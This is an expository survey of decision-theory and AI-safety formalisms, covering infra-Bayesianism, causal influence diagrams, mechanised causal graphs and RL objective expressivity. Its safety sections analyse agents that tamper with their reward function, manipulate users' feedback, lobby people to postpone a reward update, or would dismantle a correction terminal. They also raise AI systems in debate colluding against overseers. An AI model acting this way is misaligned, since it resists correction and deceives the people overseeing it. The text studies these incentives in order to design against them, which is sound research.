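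Newcomb's problem also counts as causal if the person sees the contents only after choosing. The environment "full if she takes one box, empty if she takes both" gives the right result for each choice, which is enough to satisfy the definition. The label "causal" therefore describes which results are possible, regardless of how the world produces them.

### Pseudocausal hypotheses

A hypothesis is pseudocausal if a belief over histories alone can reproduce it. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor has two possible histories. In one, the person takes one box and gets $1,000,000. In the other, she takes both, finds the opaque box empty, and gets $1,000. When she evaluates taking one box, the history in which she takes both counts as infinitely good, so the worst case is $1,000,000. The worst case for taking both is $1,000, which is lower, so she takes one box.

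Converting Newcomb's problem into either histories or environments thus preserves it. Counterfactual mugging, another problem with a perfect predictor, is preserved only by the conversion into histories. The predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts she would have paid after tails.

The belief over histories contains two distributions and their mixtures:

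- with probability ½ the coin lands tails and she pays, and with probability ½ it lands heads and she gets the prize
- with probability ½ the coin lands tails and she refuses, and with probability ½ it lands heads and she gets nothing.

If she plans to pay, the distribution in which she refuses contradicts her plan half the time, so it has infinite expected value. The worst case is then the distribution in which she pays, worth ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = $4,950. If she plans to refuse, the worst case is worth $0, so she plans to pay.

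No belief over environments gives these results. An environment has to determine, before she does anything, whether she gets the prize, so the chance of the prize cannot depend on her policy.

### Why a Bayesian does not need the distinction

A Bayesian agent can treat histories and environments as interchangeable. A distribution over histories gives the probability of each observation given everything before it, and these probabilities describe an environment. If an action has probability zero, the distribution does not determine what would follow, so the environment's response can be chosen arbitrarily. Conversely, an environment and probabilities for the agent's actions together give a distribution over histories.

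The computed environment has one fixed probability for the prize, so the prize cannot depend on what the agent would do after tails. A set of distributions can represent this dependence, because one member combines the prize with paying and another combines no prize with refusing. Converting each member into an environment separately loses this link, because the distribution in which the agent pays does not specify what happens if she refuses after tails. If we fill this gap in the obvious way, by letting her keep her $100, then an agent who refuses may still face the environment with the prize, and an agent who pays may face the one without it. The worst case is then ½ × (−$100) = −$50 for paying and $0 for refusing, so she refuses.

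Kosoy and Appel restore the conversion by instead filling the gap with Nirvana, a state of infinite utility that the agent never leaves. Whenever the agent does something that the history rules out, the environment sends it there. The same method works for Newcomb's problem if we want the opaque box's contents fixed before the agent chooses.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
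|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| She takes both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Without Nirvana, the worst cases would be $0 and $1,000, as in the robust MDP. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one and preserves every policy's worst-case expected utility.

They also prove a result that bears directly on robust optimization. If the transitions of a well-behaved state-by-state model with actions are always credal sets, the hypothesis it produces is causal. Such a model can therefore express counterfactual mugging only if it contains something like Nirvana.

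Infinite utility has a mathematical source, though it can look like a way of writing the desired answer into the problem. With unbounded utilities, updating on a policy may remove every distribution from the set, and the lowest value over an empty set is infinite by convention. But the modeller still has to supply the assumption that predictions match choices.

Under that assumption, taking one box in Newcomb's problem does not require infra-Bayesianism, because evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about the world, gives the same answer. The two theories give different answers in counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed tails. An evidential agent then compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses to pay. The infra-Bayesian update still counts what happens after heads, so an infra-Bayesian agent pays as planned.

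### Acausal hypotheses

A hypothesis that is not pseudocausal can still be written as a belief over complete worlds if each world includes the agent's whole policy as well as the history. Every belief function can be written in this form, which Kosoy and Appel call acausal. Including the policy is necessary when the world responds to what the agent would do in a situation that never arises.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the person sees what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor fills the box for the larger prize only if it expects her to take one box when she sees it full. "Full" and "empty" refer to this box. If we drop the policy from the record, three histories remain: she sees it full and takes one box, sees it empty and takes one box, or sees it empty and takes both. The table compares each policy's true payoff with its worst-case payoff over these histories.

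| Policy | True payoff | Value from histories alone |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take one if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both if full, one if empty | $0 | $0 |
| Always take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The conversion leaves the agent indifferent between a policy worth $1,000,000 and one worth $1,000. Suppose she intends to take one box if that box is full and both if it is empty. The converted belief allows the predictor to wrongly expect her to take both even if the box is full, and so to leave it empty. She then takes both boxes, and his prediction about the full box is never tested.

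Kosoy and Appel's condition for pseudocausality rules out such cases. With infinite Nirvana, it requires that what happens to an agent not depend on what her policy does in situations of probability zero. If she always takes both boxes, the box is full with probability zero, but the predictor's decision still depends on what she would do if it were full.

A little noise can solve the problem. Suppose the predictor's decision about the box is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Every situation then has a nonzero probability, so any false prediction brings a chance of Nirvana and cannot be the worst case. Taking only that box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty is worth $990,010, while always taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent chooses correctly.

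This argument relies on Nirvana being infinitely good. If its value is finite, it has to outweigh the harm done by a false prediction. Suppose the agent plans to take one box if it is full, but the predictor expects her always to take both. She gets $1,000 with probability 0.99 and reaches Nirvana with probability 0.01. Nirvana has to be worth at least about $99 million for her expected payoff to be no worse than $990,010. Kosoy and Appel give a general condition of this kind for hypotheses made of credal sets. Nirvana's value has to be larger, relative to ordinary payoffs, when the agent is less likely to expose a false prediction or when that prediction has a greater effect on what happens.

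State-by-state models have a related limit. Kosoy and Appel prove that any well-behaved model of this kind with actions yields a pseudocausal hypothesis, up to rescaling. Expressing the transparent version of Newcomb's problem in this form requires first updating the starting state on the agent's policy, so the transitions alone no longer specify the whole hypothesis.

### A working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. Its belief is a finite set of a-measures, each of which pairs a scaled probability distribution with a constant. An infradistribution may contain infinitely many a-measures, but the program stores only the corners, because only they can determine a worst case and the update creates no new ones. In each round, the agent calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a grid, draws an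 action from the best policy, and updates its belief on the result.

Aryal and colleagues first checked that the agent reproduces Bayesian behaviour when its belief has a single a-measure. That a-measure contains a uniform prior over possible reward probabilities, and taking the minimum over a set with one member has no effect. On four two-armed bandits, the agent's choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent that used the same random numbers. This match follows from the theory, so the experiment tests the program.

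In the next experiment, the first arm's reward probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm's between 0.4 and 0.8. Both can change every round, possibly in response to the agent, so past rewards are no guide. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4. At worst it loses 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, while an agent that always pulls the first arm can lose 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The Bayesian agents in this comparison had priors concentrated on one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

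In the experiment where the agent learns, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary probability for each arm being the 0.7 arm, but none for the world being risky. The table shows results for agents that always choose the action they currently rate highest.

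| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The figures imply that a run lasts 100 rounds and that each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average. In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls that arm once and then avoids it. In safe worlds, it typically chooses the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. It never does better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and in safe worlds it does much worse. It does better than a Bayesian agent whose prior is badly wrong, without estimating how common risky worlds are.

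For Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues put $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor's accuracy is α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent switched from two boxes to one at this threshold and earned the optimal reward at every accuracy tested. The same approach found the best policies, some of which require randomizing, in versions of Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

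The Newcomb result is weaker evidence for infra-Bayesianism than it may seem, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and had nothing to learn. Any agent with the same knowledge that compared the expected rewards of whole policies would have made the same choices. The program also lets the belief depend directly on the policy, as a belief function does, so it does not need Nirvana and does not test the conversions into histories or environments.

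The paper appeared at a workshop of a 2026 reinforcement learning conference. The program handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. Aryal and colleagues note that their regret bounds still grow linearly with the number of rounds. Their agent never has to plan what it would do after different observations within a round, so it cannot yet face counterfactual mugging or the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. They have begun extending it to decisions with several steps.

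## Redrawing safety proposals and decision theories as causal diagrams

Researchers have redrawn safety proposals and decision theories as causal diagrams so that they can compare them arrow by arrow. Each arrow represents a dependence. For example, the agent that Aryal and colleagues built takes one box in Newcomb's problem because its belief about the opaque box depends on its policy, which would be an arrow from the policy to the belief. Most of these diagrams only restate the original proposal or theory, but theorems about the diagrams show what an agent could have reason to influence.

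### Circles, squares and diamonds

A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of node. Round chance nodes stand for facts about the world, square decision nodes for an agent's choices, and diamond-shaped utility nodes for what the agent tries to maximize. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means influence, and no arrow leaves a diamond. An arrow into a square is usually dotted and means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it chooses.

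In a diagram of the water pump and its operator, a circle S₁ represents the pump's condition on the first day, a square A₁ represents the choice to run or repair it, and a diamond R₁ represents the reward. Solid arrows lead from S₁ and A₁ to R₁ and to the next day's condition, S₂. A dotted arrow leads from S₁ to A₁. Every later day repeats the pattern. If the operator has only a gauge, the diagram also has a circle for each reading, with an arrow from the pump's condition. The dotted arrows then start from the readings and past actions instead.

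The diagram contains no numbers, so it is the same whether a running pump breaks with probability 0.1 or 0.9. To calculate anything, one must add, for each circle and diamond, a function that computes its value from its parents and an independent noise term. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call a diagram with these functions a structural causal influence model. A policy supplies the missing functions at the squares. One diagram therefore fits many models, and the arrows alone support only conclusions that hold for all of them.

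### Safety proposals in one notation

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the main safety proposals of the time in this notation. It starts from an MDP and changes one feature at a time. An ordinary MDP has a fixed reward function, but in practice some physical system computes the reward, and an agent may be able to alter that system. The paper therefore adds a circle for the reward function at each step. The agent's actions can then raise the reward either by improving the state of the world or by changing the reward function.

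The table lists some of the other proposals they drew.

| Proposal | How it works | Main feature of the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimization | The agent predicts the results of each plan and scores them with its present reward function | Later changes to the reward function do not affect the score |
| Counterfactual oracle | A question-answering system earns reward for accuracy in an imagined world where nobody reads its answer | The answer's effect on the real world does not affect the reward |
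| Debate | Two systems argue, and the one that convinces the user earns the reward | Each system has its own squares and diamonds |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | Weaker systems answer simpler questions, the user combines their answers, and a stronger system learns from the result | The combined answer replaces the unknown correct one |
| Comprehensive AI services | Many narrow systems each do one job | One system's output is another's input |

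The oracle is meant to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies. If a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will soon be worthless, the prediction may bankrupt the company, and the system then earns full reward for accuracy. The diagram of an ordinary prediction system has a path from the answer through the world to the reward, and the oracle's diagram does not.

No fixed procedure turns a proposal into a diagram, so these drawings are re-descriptions. Everitt and colleagues require that the arrows match the effects of interventions, and that d-separation, the rule for reading independences off a graph, not imply any independence that the real system lacks. Within these limits, the modeller decides how finely to divide the variables. For example, the reward function can be part of the state or have its own node. Both drawings can be accurate, but only the second makes tampering with the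 reward function visible.

### Reward modelling and CIRL

In reward modelling, an agent learns a model of the reward from human feedback, such as ratings, and tries to score well on that model. In a CIRL game, a human who knows the reward acts alongside a robot that does not. Everitt and colleagues note that the two diagrams look very similar if one treats the human's actions in CIRL as feedback, but the arrows differ.

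| | Reward modelling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the human provides | Feedback on what has happened so far | Actions in the shared world |
| What this input affects | Later rewards, through the reward model | The next state, and what the robot knows |
| How her preferences affect the reward | Only through the feedback | Directly |
| Whether the agent sees its rewards | Yes | No |

In symbols, let Θ be the human's preferences, Dₜ her feedback at step t, and M the reward model. In reward modelling, Dₜ depends on Θ and on all states and actions up to step t, and the reward is

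Rₜ = M(Sₜ | D₁, …, Dₜ₋₁).

The agent's first action therefore affects the first piece of feedback, which affects the second reward. This path, A₁ → D₁ → R₂, does not pass through any later state. In CIRL, the reward depends directly on the state and on Θ, so there is no such path.

Suppose an assistant can serve either one cup of tea or two cups of hot water an hour. The user values a cup of tea at 1 and hot water at 0, but the assistant can talk her into praising hot water. In reward modelling, her praise could train the reward model to score hot water at 1 a cup. Hot water would then earn 2 an hour and tea only 1, so the assistant would gain by manipulating her. In CIRL, hot water is still worth 0, whatever she says.

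A CIRL robot may still have reason to influence what the human does, but her actions matter only through their effects on the world and what the robot learns from them. The direct arrow from Θ to the reward is also an assumption. A real robot has no direct access to a person's preferences, so it must estimate them using a model of her behavior. If it uses a model in which coaxed praise counts as sincere, it may serve hot water too.

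### What the arrows prove

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that these are the right paths to look for. Suppose a website can show a user a calm post or an angry one. The calm post leaves her calm, and she clicks on it with probability 0.5. The angry post makes her angry, and she clicks on it with probability 0.7. If she saw the angry post but stayed calm, she would click on it with probability 0.4.

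The best policy is to show the angry post. We can test whether its success depends on changing her mood by keeping the angry post and giving her the mood that the calm post would have produced. The probability of a click drops from 0.7 to 0.4, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on her mood. In general, an agent has this incentive on a variable X when, under every optimal policy, expected utility would change if X took the value that some other decision would have given it and everything else followed the actual decision.

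By the theorem, a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path along the arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model with these arrows has the incentive. If there is no such path, no model has it, because either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility. If there is a path, one can construct a model in which the decision changes the utility through X.

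The website's designers can remove the path by rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones and basing the predictions on the user's mood before she saw the post. The calm post then scores 0.5 and the angry post 0.4, so the system shows the calm one. Everitt and colleagues warn that the predictions must describe the original user and exclude any effect of earlier posts on her opinions.

They also prove criteria for three related questions.

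- Could the agent benefit from knowing X? This applies only if the decision does not affect X. Add an arrow from X to the decision. The answer is yes if X is not d-separated from the utilities that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes.
- Could every optimal policy respond to changes in X? First remove the arrows from observations that cannot help the agent. The answer is yes if a path still leads from X to the decision.
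- Could the agent benefit from setting X itself? After the same removal, the answer is yes if a path leads from X to a utility node.

In one example, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, while gender affects neither. By the second criterion, the system may have an incentive to respond to race but has none to respond to gender. Withholding the school's name from the system removes the incentive.

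The criterion for control incentives applies to the redrawn proposals once the policies for all decisions except the agent's first are fixed. In reward modelling, the path A₁ → D₁ → R₂ means that the agent could have an incentive to influence the feedback. No model with either diagram gives the agent an incentive to change the human's preferences, but only because both diagrams, having no arrow into Θ, assume that those preferences cannot change. Modelling a system that alters people's preferences would require a different diagram.

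These theorems go beyond redescription because they hold for every model that fits a diagram. They do not reduce reward modelling problems to CIRL games or the reverse. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria cannot compare the strengths of incentives, that the modeller has to know the causal relationships, and that diagrams do not easily represent relationships that change over time.

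*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies the same kind of analysis to agents that might tamper with their reward function or its inputs. It describes design principles that together can stop both kinds of tampering from being instrumental goals, meaning useful steps towards more reward. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), others have since used related models to define honesty, deception and manipulation in AI systems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalize the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

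### Two agents with the same diagram

Leaving out the functions can hide the one feature that makes a design safer. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, designed an agent whose reward function people can replace through an input terminal while it is running. Without a safeguard, such an agent might try to delay an unwelcome replacement or bring about a favourable one. Holtman's safety layer compensates the agent for each change. If the reward function changes from p to i, the agent receives

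(the most it could expect to earn if p applied forever) − (the most it could expect to earn if i applied forever).

In his simulation, an agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. At first, a petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. After the sixth step, people update the reward function so that a petrol car is worth −2, unless the agent lobbies them to postpone the update. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby.

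The table compares never lobbying with lobbying once, assuming that each act of lobbying delays the update by one step and that there is no discounting. The baseline agent has no safety layer.

| | Never lobbies | Lobbies once |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol cars before the update | 6 × 20 = 120 | 6 × 20 + 18 = 138 |
| Electric cars after the update | 19 × 10 = 190 | 18 × 10 = 180 |
| **Baseline agent's total** | 310 | 318 |
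| Compensation | 19 × (20 − 10) = 190 | 18 × (20 − 10) = 180 |
| **Total with the safety layer** | 500 | 498 |

The baseline agent gains 8 by lobbying, while the agent with the safety layer loses 2. In Holtman's simulations of this first scenario, the baseline agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and the agent with the safety layer never lobbied.

Holtman then drew a causal influence diagram of the agent with the safety layer and found that it also fitted the baseline agent perfectly. At each step, the diagram has one circle for the terminal's signals, one for the rest of the world, a square for the action and a diamond for the reward. The two agents differ only in their reward functions, which take their inputs from the same circles, so the arrows are the same.

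A more detailed diagram would not solve the problem. The terminal's circle represents both the current reward function and the previous one, which the agent needs to notice a change. Only the agent with the safety layer uses the previous function to compute its reward, so splitting the circle in two would give that agent's diagram an extra arrow. But the same arrow would appear if the agent instead earned a bonus for every change, which would encourage it to provoke changes.

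This is consistent with the theorem about control incentives. Both agents have a path from their actions through the terminal's signal to the reward, so at least one model with this diagram has an incentive to control the signal. The baseline agent is such a model, but in the agent with the safety layer, the compensation cancels the effect. Redrawing the agents as causal diagrams preserves what they know and what influences what, but loses the difference in their behaviour.

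### One diagram for the world and one for the plan

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses two diagrams for each agent. One shows how the agent acts, observes and keeps records in the learning world, which for a deployed agent is the real world. The other shows the planning world, a model the agent builds from those records. At every step, the agent builds a new planning world, finds the best policy in it, and takes that policy's first action in the learning world. The designer can deliberately make the planning world differ from the learning world.

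Suppose an agent's reward function counts new paperclips. One action makes ten paperclips. Another makes none, but uses the terminal to enter a new reward function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ per step. If the planning world includes a working terminal, the agent enters the new function. Holtman changes the planning world so that every reward depends on the terminal's present signal instead of later ones. He also removes the arrows that run from the signals to the agent's actions. In this changed world, entering a new function doesn't affect later rewards, so the agent makes paperclips.

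The real terminal still works because the agent uses the latest signal whenever it builds a new planning world. A single diagram cannot show this arrangement, because the arrow from a future signal to the agent's future action has to be present in the learning world, where people can correct the agent, and absent from the planning world.

Holtman calls an agent indifferent to a node if expected utility in the planning world stays the same no matter what determines that node's value. The agent is indifferent to a node if a path leads to it from a decision but no path leads from it to a utility. This safety property is therefore visible in the planning diagram, whereas showing it for the 2020 design took a long proof.

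Holtman also states that the 2021 agent behaves exactly like the 2020 one. The earlier proof supports this because it shows that the 2020 agent always takes the action that would be best if its current reward function never changed. The 2021 planning world poses the same problem. The two agents therefore make the same choices if the 2021 agent's predictions are accurate, both break ties the same way, and the signal affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. The correspondence is more than a re-description because it preserves the policy, although the two agents compute their rewards differently.

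They also share the same weaknesses. Both ignore changes they could foresee. In one of the 2020 simulations, the agent stopped production just before the update so it could build equipment for making petrol cars, and it never used that equipment.

The agent's indifference to the signal also does not extend to the terminal or the people around it. The agent could still take the terminal apart to make paperclips from the metal. The planning diagram has paths through the people, even though it has none through the signal. In another 2020 simulation, people disable the petrol-car equipment if the factory keeps ignoring their updates. The agent plans as if updates will have no effect, so it expects them to do this, and at some intermediate levels of lobbying power it still lobbies.

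### Three decision theories on one graph

A causal diagram of Newcomb's problem needs a node for how the agent decides, because the predictor responds to that. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses graphs in which every ordinary variable has an extra parent, called its mechanism, which sets the variable's probability distribution given its other parents.

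In Newcomb's problem, let D be the person's decision, P the prediction and U the money she gets. Arrows lead from D and P to U. The mechanism of D is her decision rule, D̃, and the mechanism of P is P̃. An arrow leads from D̃ to P̃ because how the predictor forecasts her choice depends on her decision rule. This graph includes a probability for each decision, which an influence diagram does not.

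MacDermott and colleagues write each of three decision theories as a calculation on this graph. Let the predictor be right 99 per cent of the time, and let "Obs" stand for anything the person observes before choosing. In the standard problem, she observes nothing relevant.

- Evidential decision theory maximizes E[U | D = d, Obs]. Taking one box is evidence of a one-boxing rule, and so of a full box. It is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.
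- Causal decision theory maximizes E[U | do(D = d), Obs]. Forcing D removes the arrow from D̃ to D, so the choice reveals nothing about the prediction. If the opaque box is full with probability p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more.
- Functional decision theory maximizes E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]. Forcing the rule changes both the decision and the prediction, so the values are again $990,000 and $11,000.

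Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, had already written formulas for evidential, causal and functional decision theory, but they drew separate graphs for the causal and functional agents. Their evidential and causal formulas match those of MacDermott and colleagues (2023). Their functional formula differs because it sets only the decision function's output for the agent's actual observation, while the 2023 formula sets the whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer setting the whole policy and that the difference matters in certain problems with several agents.

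MacDermott and colleagues offer their functional formula as a new definition and do not prove that it always leads to the same decisions as the old one, so their account of functional decision theory is a re-description, though a precise one. According to the 2017 paper, the three theories must agree if every correlation between the action and other variables, apart from the decision function itself, results from the action's effects. The differences between the theories therefore don't matter in an ordinary MDP, where nobody predicts the agent.

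### What the shared graph settles

Unlike causal decision theory, functional decision theory chooses a rule without taking the current observation into account, which makes it "updateless", and uses a broader notion of causation. MacDermott and colleagues separate these two features and get six theories.

The table gives their advice in three problems. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the person has already seen that the box with the larger prize is full. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, she and a copy of herself each cooperate or defect without communicating.

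| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | both | cooperate |
| Causal | both | both | defect |
| Functional, with updating | one box | both | cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

(One sentence in the paper has causal decision theory taking one box in the transparent version, but the paper's own formula and table give both.)

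In the transparent column, functional decision theory takes one box because it is updateless, not because it uses a broader notion of causation. All the updateless theories take one box there, and none of the others do. Before an agent sees the box, planning to take only that box if it is full is worth far more than planning to take both. An agent who updates on seeing a full box no longer counts the chance of finding it empty.

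The graph also shows when a problem of this kind is badly posed. Suppose the predictor forecasts the person's actual choice, which she makes after seeing the box. The prediction and the choice then depend on each other, so the arrows form a loop. Someone who takes one box only when it is empty would make every prediction wrong. The loop disappears if the prediction depends instead on her rule for choosing.

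### Which arrows to draw

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows what the shared notation leaves open. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

Both players run the same program. Changing a player's rule can mean changing only what her own copy of the program does. The graph then has arrows from the shared program to each player's rule but none between the rules, so her twin's choice stays fixed and she gains $1,000 by defecting. It can also mean changing what the program does wherever it runs. The graph then has an arrow from her rule to her twin's, and cooperating is worth $1,000,000 against $1,000 for defecting.

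Updateless causal decision theory and functional decision theory use the same formula here, E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)], but recommend opposite actions because their causal graphs differ in which arrow they include.

An experiment can help measure the effect that a physical arrow represents. Researchers could randomly assign choices to people facing Newcomb's problem, in a way the predictor could not foresee, and record what they earn. This would give the probabilities that causal decision theory needs. Evidential decision theory needs only observations of what similar people chose and earned. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody knows, even in principle, how an agent could learn the effect represented by the arrow between the twins' rules. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The problem is to work out what would follow if a program gave an output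 that logic rules out.

The difficulty also affects problems with only one agent. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. As in Newcomb's problem, the larger stake depends on a hidden factor that correlates with the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares make the prediction, but not the lesion, depend on the agent's decision function, because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not. Their agent therefore takes one box and smokes. This distinction is plausible, but it comes from the descriptions of the two problems rather than the correlations, which look alike in both.

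The results of the incentive criteria also depend on the agent's decision theory. In the Newcomb graph, no path leads from D through the prediction to U, so a causal agent has no incentive to influence the prediction. An agent that chooses its rule may have that incentive, because a path does run from D̃ through the prediction to U. MacDermott and colleagues hope that mechanised graphs will allow the same incentive analysis for agents with other decision theories. They see a practical risk in safety designs, such as debate, that rely on AI systems to keep each other honest. If the systems reason like the twins, they may cooperate with each other against their human overseers.

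## Proving that one formalism cannot express another

Most proofs that a translation is impossible fix what the translation must preserve, then give one object that the target formalism cannot represent. Similarly, Holtman's two factory agents share a causal influence diagram, but only one lobbies, so the diagram alone does not determine whether an agent will lobby.

A proof that one formalism cannot express another needs only one object from the source formalism that has no equivalent in the target, because a translation has to work for every object. The target usually contains infinitely many candidates, so the proof normally rules them all out with a property that everything in the target has and the chosen object lacks. For example, every causal graph can be translated into a factored space, but the reverse fails because every causal graph obeys an axiom about independence that a list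 of numbers and its mean violate.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to do well on an objective its designers specify. The usual objective is expected discounted reward, where each reward depends only on the latest transition (a state, the action taken there and the next state). *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares these Markov rewards with 16 other ways to specify an objective.

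One way to compare formalisms is to separate the environment, which has finitely many states and actions, from the objective. The comparison covers only stationary policies, in which the probability of each action depends only on the current state. In a given environment, an objective ranks all such policies, with ties allowed. Formalism X can express formalism Y if, in every environment, X can produce every ranking that Y can.

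The paper settles whether one formalism can express the other for all 289 ordered pairs of the 17 formalisms, counting each formalism paired with itself. It can in 141 pairs and cannot in 148. Some formalisms are equally expressive, so the 17 form the 11 groups in the table. A trajectory is the infinite sequence of states and actions produced by following a policy.

| Group | How an objective ranks policies | Other groups it can express |
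|---|---|---|
| Policy orderings | States the ranking directly | All |
| Functions of the policy | Gives each policy a number | All but policy orderings and orderings of outcomes |
| Orderings of outcomes (3 formalisms) | Ranks the distributions over trajectories that policies produce | All but policy orderings and functions of the policy |
| Functions of outcomes (3 formalisms) | Gives each such distribution a number | The seven below |
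| Functions of trajectories (3 formalisms) | Gives each trajectory a number and averages | Reward machines, Markov rewards, long-run averages, temporal logic |
| Functions of the expected total | Applies a function to expected discounted reward | Markov rewards |
| Regularized rewards | Adjusts each reward for how random the policy is in that state | Markov rewards |
| Reward machines | Let rewards depend on a finite memory of past events | Markov rewards |
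| Markov rewards | Expected discounted reward | None |
| Long-run averages | Average reward per step in the limit | None |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula about the trajectory is true | None |

Policy orderings are the most expressive by definition. The formalisms just below them fall into two groups, one containing functions that assign each policy a number and the other containing orderings of outcomes. Neither group can express everything the other can. A function of the policy can distinguish two policies that differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, while an ordering of outcomes cannot, because both policies produce the same trajectories. An ordering of outcomes can put safety first and use speed only to break ties. No function of the policy can reproduce this ranking, because each of the uncountably many levels of safety would need its own interval of numbers,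 and the real line can contain only countably many disjoint intervals.

The three least expressive formalisms cannot express one another either. A temporal-logic formula is either true or false, so in a deterministic environment it cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies. A long-run average is unaffected by anything that happens only at the start, such as which of two roads someone took to the same town.

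Discounted Markov rewards cannot express a preference that jumps sharply as a policy changes gradually. Suppose a watchman leaves a vault unlocked each night with probability α, and the first time he does, the contents are lost permanently. The owner ranks α = 0 first and all other values equal last. Temporal logic can express this ranking with the formula "the vault is never left unlocked", which is true with probability 1 if α = 0 and 0 otherwise. But expected discounted reward is continuous in α. For example, with a reward of 1 for each day the contents are safe and a discount of 0.9, it is 10 at α = 0 and 9.91 at α = 0.001. Any Markov reward that ties all positive values of α must therefore also tie α = 0 with them, so it cannot give the owner's ranking.

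### Two equivalences

One of the formalisms that give each trajectory a number applies a function to the trajectory's total discounted reward, then averages over trajectories. Subramani and colleagues prove that this is as expressive as assigning a number to each trajectory directly, even though the function's only input is the total. They choose the rewards so that the total encodes the whole trajectory.

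Suppose there is one state and two actions, A with a reward of 0 and B with a reward of 1, and the discount is 0.1. A trajectory that begins B, A, B, B has a total discounted reward of 1.011…, so the digits list the actions. A function of this total can therefore check, for example, whether the third action is the same as the first. This encoding works in any finite environment if the transitions have rewards 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the discount is less than 1 divided by the number of transitions. With ten transitions and a discount of exactly 0.1, two different trajectories could have the same total, because 0.999… equals 1.

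Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this proof needs numbers with unlimited precision. A computer that stores 16 digits per number could recover only the first 16 actions.

The other equivalence concerns objectives with several reward functions. One formalism computes the expected discounted total for each reward function and then combines the totals into a single number. It can express every function of the distribution over trajectories. The proof gives each transition its own reward function, which equals 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. The totals then form the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy makes each transition, with later ones discounted.

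The occupancy measure determines what a stationary policy does in every state it reaches. For example, if the entries for two actions in a state are 7 and 3, the policy takes the first action 70 per cent of the time. These action probabilities fix the distribution over trajectories, so a function of the occupancy measure can be rewritten as a function of the trajectory distribution, and vice versa. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions may need 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 reward functions.

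This proof fails for policies that depend on history. Suppose one policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, while another makes that random choice once and repeats the chosen action forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, both policies have an occupancy of 5 for each action. If a reward machine gives a reward of 1 whenever an action repeats the previous one, the first policy has an expected discounted return of 4.5 and the second has 9.

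### Different music in two rooms

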